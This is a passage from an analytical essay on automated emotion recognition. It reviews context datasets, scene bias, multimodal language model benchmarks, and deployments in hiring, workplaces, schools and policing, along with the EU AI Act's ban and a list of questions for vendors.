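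Surprisingly, a program that cannot see the face does almost as well as one that sees only the face. Some of its accuracy comes from real information in posture and other people. For still images, some may also come from the way the dataset was split, because a network can recognise a room it saw in training. *Global-Local Attention for Emotion Recognition* (2021) points out that the training and test images in CAER-S are correlated. The paper's new version of the dataset takes the two sets of frames from separate clips, and it proved harder.

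Researchers score programs on EMOTIC by average precision. The program ranks everyone in the test set by its score for a category, and average precision is high if people with that label rank near the top. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the category's share of the test set. The table compares Kosti and colleagues' results with those in *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (Abbas, Umair and Hameed, 2026), which used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to encode the scene. The "body" crop includes the face where it is visible.

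| Category | Body only (2020) | Body and scene (2020) | Body and scene (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 84.6 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Happiness | 51.6 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| Surprise | 17.0 | 18.8 | 10.3 |
| Fear | 12.9 | 14.1 | 10.4 |
| Embarrassment | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Average of all 26 | 22.4 | 27.4 | 34.5 |

In 2020, adding the scene helped most with sadness, whose score rose from 6.2 to 19.7, and suffering, whose score rose from 4.4 to 18.8. Happiness scored 22 points higher in 2026 than in 2020, but most of the rise in the average came from categories that are not in the table. The lower 2026 scores for fear and surprise may reflect differences in training. Nothing in the table suggests that seeing the whole scene has made embarrassment recognisable.

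Context helps more when it includes an object that distinguishes one category from another. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) used recordings of students studying on their own, and adding the surroundings raised accuracy on "distraction" by 19 per cent. If only the face is visible, a student looking down at a book presumably looks much the same as one looking down at a phone.

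Adding the voice helps more on some sets of clips than on others. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, list scores on MER2023, a set of film and television clips. A network that used only the picture had an F1 score of 61 per cent, one that used only the sound had 85 per cent, and the best combined system had 90 per cent. On the DFEW film clips, however, a system that used picture, sound and words was right about as often as a picture-only network (74.4 and 74.6 per cent of the time). The combined system found 10 per cent of the disgusted clips, and the picture-only network found 18 per cent. Actors in the MER2023 clips may have put more of the emotion into their voices.

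### The sad guest at the party

The scene can also mislead a network. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of guests at parties with balloons, and annotators labelled 980 of the guests happy. A network that ignores the guests and labels every picture with balloons "happy" is right 98 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about the other 20 guests, for whom a reading of the person would have been most useful.

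Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective*, measured how strongly scenes and labels go together. They used software to sort the images by type of place and then calculated the entropy of each type:

H = −(p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p))

Here p is the share of pictures from that type of place with a given label, such as "happy". Entropy is 1 if half of them have the label and 0 if all or none do. The party pictures above would score 0.14. In EMOTIC, about 45 per cent of the place types that Yang and colleagues examined for happiness had an entropy of zero, as did about 40 per cent of those for anger. Place types with very few pictures inflate these figures, since a type with a single picture always scores zero. But celebrations appeared almost exclusively with the happy label, and small numbers are unlikely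 to explain this.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the annotators are partly responsible, because they tended, without much thought, to give positive labels to people surrounded by greenery. If so, some sad guests are labeled "happy" in the dataset, and a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

The main remedies try to separate the person's contribution from the scene's. Yang and colleagues' method first groups the training scenes into types. It then estimates what the label would be if the same person appeared in each type of scene, and averages the answers:

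P(label | do(person)) = Σ P(label | person, scene z)·P(z)

The sum runs over all scene types z, and P(z) is how common each type is. Suppose a guest with a downcast face has an 80 per cent chance of being labelled "happy" at a party and a 10 per cent chance elsewhere, and parties make up 30 per cent of scenes. The average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, so being at a party no longer determines the label by itself.

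*Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024) uses a second branch to predict the label from the scene alone, then removes that prediction's influence from the final answer. In *AGCD-Net*, Devi, Bohi and Kumar (2025) correct the scene's features before combining them with the face, and the strength of the correction depends on the face.

Devi and colleagues added each of the three remedies to CAER-Net, which scored 73.5 per cent on the still images. Averaging over scenes raised the score to 74.8 per cent, subtracting the scene's prediction to 75.9 and the face-guided correction to 76.0. Their complete system reached 90.7 per cent, but it scored 88.8 without the correction, so a stronger image network accounts for most of the gain. Abbas and colleagues tried simplified versions of the first two remedies on EMOTIC and found no improvement. The scores were 34.0 and 34.4, against 34.5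 for the plain system. Each system was run only once, so these differences mean little.

These tests show little about whether a network can recognize a sad guest at a party. The test pictures come from the same collections as the training pictures, so a network that answers "happy" at every party still benefits from doing so, and a network that stopped could even score lower. A better test would include only people whose labeled emotion is unusual for the setting.

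### Asking a language model about a face

Multimodal language models can be asked about pictures and, in some cases, video and sound, and they answer in words. A developer can ask one which emotion a face shows without training it on any expression dataset.

In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 images from the test sets of RAF-DB, FER+, AffectNet and SFEW. Each model had to choose from a list of labels. The table gives results for five of the models, in per cent.

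| Model | Accuracy | Happiness | Fear | Disgust | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 82 | 43 | 42 | 9 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 61 | 86 | 3 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 57 | 81 | 42 | 40 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55 | 74 | 22 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash did best of the 20, but its 73 per cent on RAF-DB is well below the 93 per cent of the best specialised classifiers. GPT-5 and GPT-4o scored so low because they answered "neutral" for most of the blurry images. The list had no "can't tell" option, and "neutral" was the closest to it. Companies have released newer models since, so these figures probably understate what is possible now. The images also show only faces, without the surroundings that a general model might use best.

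Zhang and colleagues then trained a smaller model on about 360,000 labelled faces, and it reached 69 per cent. It also explains its answers, but it learned to do so from explanations that another model had written to fit the correct labels. That model was given each face with its label, plus rules such as frowning for anger. A user who reads that a man is angry because his brow is furrowed may take this as evidence, but it only repeats the assumption that angry people scowl.

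The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model's answers match those of human experts. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The benchmark's standard prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detected three had to make up 22. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance. With a prompt that set no number, its agreement with them was 0.43 on the five emotions they agreed about most, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.47.

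Hallmen and colleagues also asked 11 open models a separate question about each emotion ("Does this face express X?") and recorded the probability of "yes". Average agreement rose from 0.43 with written lists to 0.55, which is higher than the agreement between two experts. This result required converting the probabilities to the experts' scale, which can't be done without expert ratings for the dataset. Without the conversion, the average was 0.42. On real photographs of posed expressions, asking separate questions improved accuracy by only three points on average, and two models did worse.

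Matching experts is also a modest achievement on this benchmark. Agreement between two experts was just 0.20 over all 40 emotions, and on "interest" they agreed less than chance would predict. The portraits are generated and show no one's real feelings, so the ratings can only be about how the faces look.

### When the face, the voice and the words disagree

The embarrassed student who smiles at an insult gives conflicting evidence, and newer benchmarks include such cases on purpose. Han and colleagues assembled 1,500 film and television clips. In a third of the clips, the picture matches the final emotion label but the voice does not. In another third, only the voice matches the label, and in the rest the picture and voice agree. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

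| Model | Sources | Only the picture matches | Only the voice matches | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Sound, text | 29 | 53 | 48 |
| Chat-UniVi | Picture, text | 43 | 42 | 50 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | All | 48 | 60 | 59 |
| MoSEAR | All | 58 | 65 | 68 |

Emotion-LLaMA, a language model adapted for emotion, was 12 points less accurate when the picture indicated the correct emotion than when the voice did. Han and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the model's input, which has 256 units for the picture and one for the sound. The model gave far more weight to the single dense sound unit. When they copied that unit until there were 256 of each, the bias reversed. The model had evidently not learned which source to rely on in which situation. The researchers' system, MoSEAR, processes the sources in separate modules and shifts weight towards the picture when the sound dominates.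 It cut the gap to about seven points.

The labels in this benchmark deserve some suspicion because one of the models being tested helped produce them. GPT-4o labelled the picture and the sound separately, Emotion-LLaMA labelled the whole clip, and each clip got the majority label. Three people checked the labels.

Other work also finds that models neglect the face. *AV-EMO-Reasoning* (2025) reports that models tend to follow the sound when it conflicts with the video, although the sound is not more reliable overall, and that combining the two does not clearly beat using the better one alone. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) examines models that rely on the words. Its annotators judged the transcript, then the muted video, then the full clip, and said which source had been decisive. This is a sensible way to find clips in which the words mislead, but in an early version a language model that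 read only the transcript still solved 45 per cent of the English clips meant to mislead it.

Models can do better if they have some measure of how much weight to give the face. In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o-mini estimated valence from a person's face and the context, and its estimates correlated at .58 with the reference ratings. The correlation rose to .68 when the prompt also took into account how expressive the face was.

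Sometimes there may be no single correct label. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) found that many remarks in dialogue datasets have no clear agreed label. It therefore counted a language model's answer as correct if it matched any annotator's label, and eight models scored between 79 and 93 per cent on dialogue from one dataset. The models agreed with one another mostly on neutral and positive remarks.

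### What an informed observer still does not know

Developers can fairly claim that context brings software closer to a well-informed observer. In the mock interview, a transcript would include the remark that the student's answer was "not very impressive", which a system could use as good evidence against reporting "happy". Such errors are common enough to be worth removing.

The labels still come from observers, though. EMOTIC's are crowd workers' guesses about strangers, and CAER's are annotators' impressions of actors. The dataset described in *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (2025) at least labels expression and emotion separately in each of its 1,303 recordings of 121 people watching emotional videos. Researchers can therefore count how often a program trained on the expression labels gets the emotion wrong.

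Much of the context that matters is also never on camera. One clip in Han and colleagues' benchmark shows a man who speaks calmly while his face shows sorrow, because his wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. Viewers know this from the plot, but an office camera would not capture that kind of background. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2025), a review of emotion theories, gives the example of two people in the same traffic jam, one furious at being late and the other in no hurry and barely bothered. A recording of the road would be identical for both. The review lists culture, values and goals among the influences on emotion, and describes individual goals and values as hard to quantify.

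The review's suggestions for capturing more information include microphones, wearable sensors and software that analyses what people say to each other. Each would also tell the system's owner more about people. To interpret one worker's smile, a system would need a view of the room and a record of what a colleague had just said, so it would also collect data on the colleague. Knowing whether the two are friends, or whether the remark was an old joke between them, would require a much longer record of both people.

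## Use of these systems on workers, students and suspects

Employers, schools and police forces rarely have the long record of a person that would make a smile easier to interpret. Some have still used software or trained staff to judge people's expressions. The harm from a wrong judgement depends on what the organisation does with it, and on whether the person can find out about it and object.

### Job applicants

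The company HireVue runs recorded interviews in which job applicants answer set questions on camera. Its software rates the applicants' suitability, and employers usually see them grouped into tiers by their predicted likelihood of success. SHRM, an association of human resources staff, reports in *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening* that until 2020 the ratings took account of facial movements such as smiling and furrowing the brow.

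HireVue's models related an interview to performance in a particular job, so they did not have to name an emotion. But according to EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, the company had also claimed to measure broader qualities, including "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC had complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2019.

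HireVue stopped scoring faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that it did so because, for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far more weakly with performance than the other parts of the assessment and added little once the software had analysed the applicant's words. The chief executive told SHRM that public concern about AI had also influenced the decision.

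HireVue had a commercial reason to find the opposite, which makes the result more believable. Faces may still predict performance in some customer-facing jobs, where Zuloaga said there was a correlation and where smiling may be part of the work. Even there, a smile in an interview can mislead. A program that rewarded smiles would have given credit to the insulted students who smiled in the mock interviews.

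Applicants bear the errors, and employers cannot identify wrongful rejections because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Applicants would also struggle to contest the result because the algorithm was secret, as EPIC's *In re HireVue* objects. HireVue's chief executive replied that publishing the algorithms would not help, since there were thousands of them, each fitted to one role at one company.

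HireVue also published an outside audit, which found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors examined only one assessment, a ready-made one for people early in their careers. Fairness also does not establish validity, since a program that scored applicants at random would treat every group alike.

### Employees

In the best-documented workplace case, Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, not their faces. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that this breached several parts of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the authority wanted the bank to weigh employees' interests separately, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable. The same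 argument applies to cameras. Most of the people flagged as angry in the invented office were false alarms, and a worker in that position has to dispute the alarm with the person who decides their pay.

Some workplace systems detect facial expressions without inferring feelings. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing installed software that opened its office doors when somebody smiled, Northeastern Global News reports. A posed smile was enough, so the software only had to detect a movement, which it does well. Workers would notice at once if it missed a smile, and could try again. Better accuracy would not remove the objection to such a door, which is that an employer is making people smile.

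### Students

*Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025) describes a trial with 150 university students in Ecuador. The system ran inside Moodle, an online learning platform. The students' own phones, tablets and laptops recorded their faces and voices, and software also analysed what they wrote in forums and assignments. Each device kept its recordings and sent only changes in the model to a central server, a method called federated learning. Teachers saw reports on the class's emotions that didn't name students, and students received encouraging messages when the system detected anxiety.

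The paper reports a precision of 87 per cent and a recall of 85 per cent for the system. These figures are little evidence of how well the cameras worked. The network that analysed faces had labels for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust and contempt, but the main results cover happiness, sadness and four emotions it had no labels for: stress, motivation, anxiety and frustration. The average precision across the six emotions in the main results is 84 per cent, not 87, though an average weighted towards common emotions could be higher.

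The training labels came mostly from actors, annotators and people posing for photos. Gutiérrez and colleagues first trained the face network on JAFFE, which they describe as pictures from uncontrolled settings, although it consists of studio poses. They later added FER2013 and AffectNet. The voice network learned from recordings of professional actors.

Two experts in educational psychology compared 120 of the software's classifications of written text with what the students had written and how they had behaved. They agreed with the software about 85 per cent of the time on happiness and 70 per cent on anxiety. This was the closest thing to a check on the students themselves, but the experts were judging classifications of text, so their agreement doesn't show what the students felt or whether the software classified their facial expressions correctly.

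Average course results rose from 71.2 to 79.7 per cent after the system was introduced, and an engagement score rose from 67.5 to 77.6. The team compared one semester with another, so easier exams or extra attention from teachers could explain the rise. The encouraging messages might also help students even if the emotion label that triggered them was wrong.

The paper also reports that students the system labelled motivated had average results of 85 per cent, compared with 65 for those it labelled frustrated. But the system checked its predictions against later changes in participation and grades, and alerted administrators to mismatches so that they could adjust the model. Such adjustments would tend to make the model label students with poor grades frustrated, and this may have produced part of the link between emotion labels and results.

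A student given a wrong label in this trial faced little more than a misplaced message. The students had consented, and could withdraw and have their data deleted. Teachers could report emotions that the system detected badly, but the paper describes no way for a student to correct a label. That would matter much more if a school attached names to the reports.

### Travellers, suspects and defendants

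Police and border officers go further and infer intentions from faces. The FBI and the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, have trained agents to assess smiles, scowls and other movements to find potential terrorists. The Waisman Center's *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science, report warns* adds that police in the United States and Europe were experimenting with software to automate such judgements when Barrett and colleagues published their review in 2019.

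Even a correct reading of fear would be weak evidence of terrorism at an airport, because people there are also afraid of flying, of missing a connection or of the officers. Terrorists are so rare among passengers that nearly every alarm would be false. A wrongly flagged traveller faces a delay, a search or worse, and can hardly contest the decision without knowing which expression prompted the officer's suspicion.

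The case of Melissa Lucio in Texas shows how much can depend on a reading of someone's demeanour, although it involved no software. Her two-year-old daughter Mariah died of a head injury in 2007. Prosecutors blamed abuse, citing bruises all over the child's body, while Lucio said Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs. According to InternetUA, a Texas Ranger testified that Lucio's lowered head and averted gaze meant guilt. The court sentenced her to death in 2008.

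People lower their heads and eyes for many reasons besides guilt, including embarrassment. A mother whose child has just died might do so out of grief or exhaustion. The ranger's testimony was only part of the case against Lucio, and it isn't clear how much weight the jury gave it.

In April 2022 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Melissa Lucio's execution two days before it was due. According to InternetUA, an opinion by Barrett and colleagues that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face helped bring this about. The opinion was probably one influence among several. Reform Austin's *Melissa Lucio's Execution Halted by Texas Court of Criminal Appeals* lists the questions that the court sent back to the trial court: whether Lucio was innocent, whether the state had presented false testimony and whether it had hidden evidence.

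Arturo Nelson, the judge who presided over Melissa Lucio's trial, ruled in 2024 that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of her innocence, as quoted in Newsday. He also found that prosecutors had suppressed evidence, which they conceded. On 24 September 2026 the appeals court rejected his findings five to four. The majority wrote that they "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence" (Runnels, 2026, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*). Lucio remains on death row, and her lawyers told the Associated Press that they would turn to the federal courts, according to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026).

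Lucio had lawyers, a public record of the testimony and 18 years of appeals to contest it, but a person whom software flags in a queue or a video interview usually has none of these.

### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service, which developers could build into their own products, would stop inferring emotional states. It closed the feature to new customers on 21 June and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites privacy, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are, and the inability to generalise the link between facial expression and emotion across uses, regions and groups of people. The company also withdrew estimates of gender, age and several other attributes, including whether a person was smiling.

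Microsoft kept the technology for tools that help people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind users. It also did not rule out inferring emotions in other ways. Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft's Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* quotes the company's new rule, which requires it to assess in advance the validity of any system that infers emotions, whether or not the system uses faces.

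### The European ban and its limits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as images of a face or recordings of a voice.

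Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act, which gives the reasons for restricting these systems in workplaces and schools, lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among their key shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues applied the same criteria in their review. The recital adds that expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person, and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring.

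The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban broadly, extending it to recruitment, admissions and online work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not to property, so an employer cannot rely on it to look for thieves. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout. A European university therefore could not use the Ecuadorian system to analyze its students' faces and voices, though this ban would not cover the analysis of their writing.

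Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as an emotion. Detecting a smile or a frown does not count either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, so the Canon door would probably be legal. It is less clear whether a hiring program that went straight from smiles to predicted job performance, without naming an emotion, would be legal too. The guidelines treat "attitude" as equivalent to emotion to stop vendors from avoiding the ban by changing their wording, but they do not settle every such case.

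Outside work and education, the EU AI Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. Shops may analyse their customers, provided they do not track their staff as well. The scientific objections in Recital 44 apply equally in shops and police stations. The argument that the ban protects people from imbalances of power is also hard to reconcile with limiting it to work and education, since police have more power over a suspect than an employer has over an applicant.

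The high-risk duties do not yet apply to these systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed them. The October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The amendment left the ban at work and in education in force. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* shows that its new prohibitions concern intimate images and child sexual abuse material, not emotions. In December 2026, people in the EU whose faces a shop or police force analyses therefore depend mainly on data protection law, as Budapest Bank's customers did.

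American law is weaker. Illinois requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their interview videos, under a law that SHRM describes as the first of its kind in the country. The requirement gives applicants notice, but someone who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

### Uses that supporters defend

Supporters point to uses in which software could help the person it observes. Several of these do not require inferring feelings. A car can warn a drowsy driver by detecting closing eyes or a nodding head, without inferring the driver's mood, and a false alarm is only a brief annoyance. A system meant to detect angry drivers would have all the problems of the office system.

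An app that describes faces to blind people can report that a person is smiling, which is what a sighted person would see. The user can then judge the person's emotion from the smile and the conversation. If the app says "happy" instead, it infers the emotion for the user and leaves out the expression it relied on.

Assessing pain requires inferring a feeling, however the law classifies it. The case for using software to do this is strongest for patients who cannot report their pain, but such reports are also the best way to check the software. Its errors would leave these patients with untreated pain or unnecessary drugs, and they could not object. Developers could test the software on patients who can speak, but they would still have to show that people with dementia or brain injuries move their faces in the same way when in pain.

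Aids for people who cannot speak can work differently, because the software may only have to detect a signal whose meaning the user has chosen. For example, a person who can raise an eyebrow on purpose could use the movement to mean "yes". Software that guesses at distress is a harder case. Because people differ so much, it would be most credible if carers had used it to work out each person's signs.

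Audience research has the best claim to need only weak evidence about individuals. Suppose that 70 per cent of amused viewers smile and 20 per cent of the others do. An advertisement that amuses 60 per cent of its viewers will produce smiles on 50 per cent of faces:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

An advertisement that amuses 40 per cent of viewers will make 40 per cent smile. With 1,000 viewers for each advertisement, chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap between two of them, so the researchers could identify the funnier one even though 16 per cent of the people who smiled at it were not amused. A mistake about one viewer's face does not harm that viewer, provided the company keeps no individual scores.

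Comparing two advertisements by how much their audiences smile fails if the audiences differ in anything besides the advertisement they watched. People smile more when they are with others, so an advertisement tested on groups could score higher than a funnier one tested on people watching alone. A larger sample would not correct this, because the error would be the same for everyone in the group.

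### Questions for a vendor

A buyer or regulator can ask vendors for evidence that matches their claims. It is much easier to show that software counts smiles accurately than to show that it detects anger.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the output describe a movement, what viewers would call the expression, or what the person feels? | The instructions that annotators received, what they could see and hear, and the list of labels |
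| How well does it work on people it has not seen before? | Precision and recall for each label on unposed recordings from a setting like the buyer's, which the vendor did not use for training |
| If it claims to detect feelings, does it match what people say they felt? | A study comparing its output with reports that people gave at the time, including how often the expression appeared without the emotion |
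| How many of its alarms will be false here? | A count of the expression in a sample of local video that trained people coded by hand, and the number of false alarms this implies per day |
| Does it make more mistakes about some groups? | Error rates by age, skin colour and disability among people with the same expression |
| What does the face add to information the buyer already has? | Results with and without the facial data, like the comparison that led HireVue to drop it |
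| Does acting on the output help anyone? | A trial with a comparison group that did not use the system |
| Can the person affected see and dispute the result? | The stored video, the movements the software detected, the name of the person who decides, and the outcomes of earlier disputes |
| Which law allows this use? | A written analysis for each country, with the medical certification if the vendor relies on the EU's medical exception |

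Many vendors will have benchmark scores but no comparison of their software's output with people's own reports of how they feel. They can still sell software that counts smiles if they describe it as that, and a buyer who needs to know how staff or students feel can ask them.
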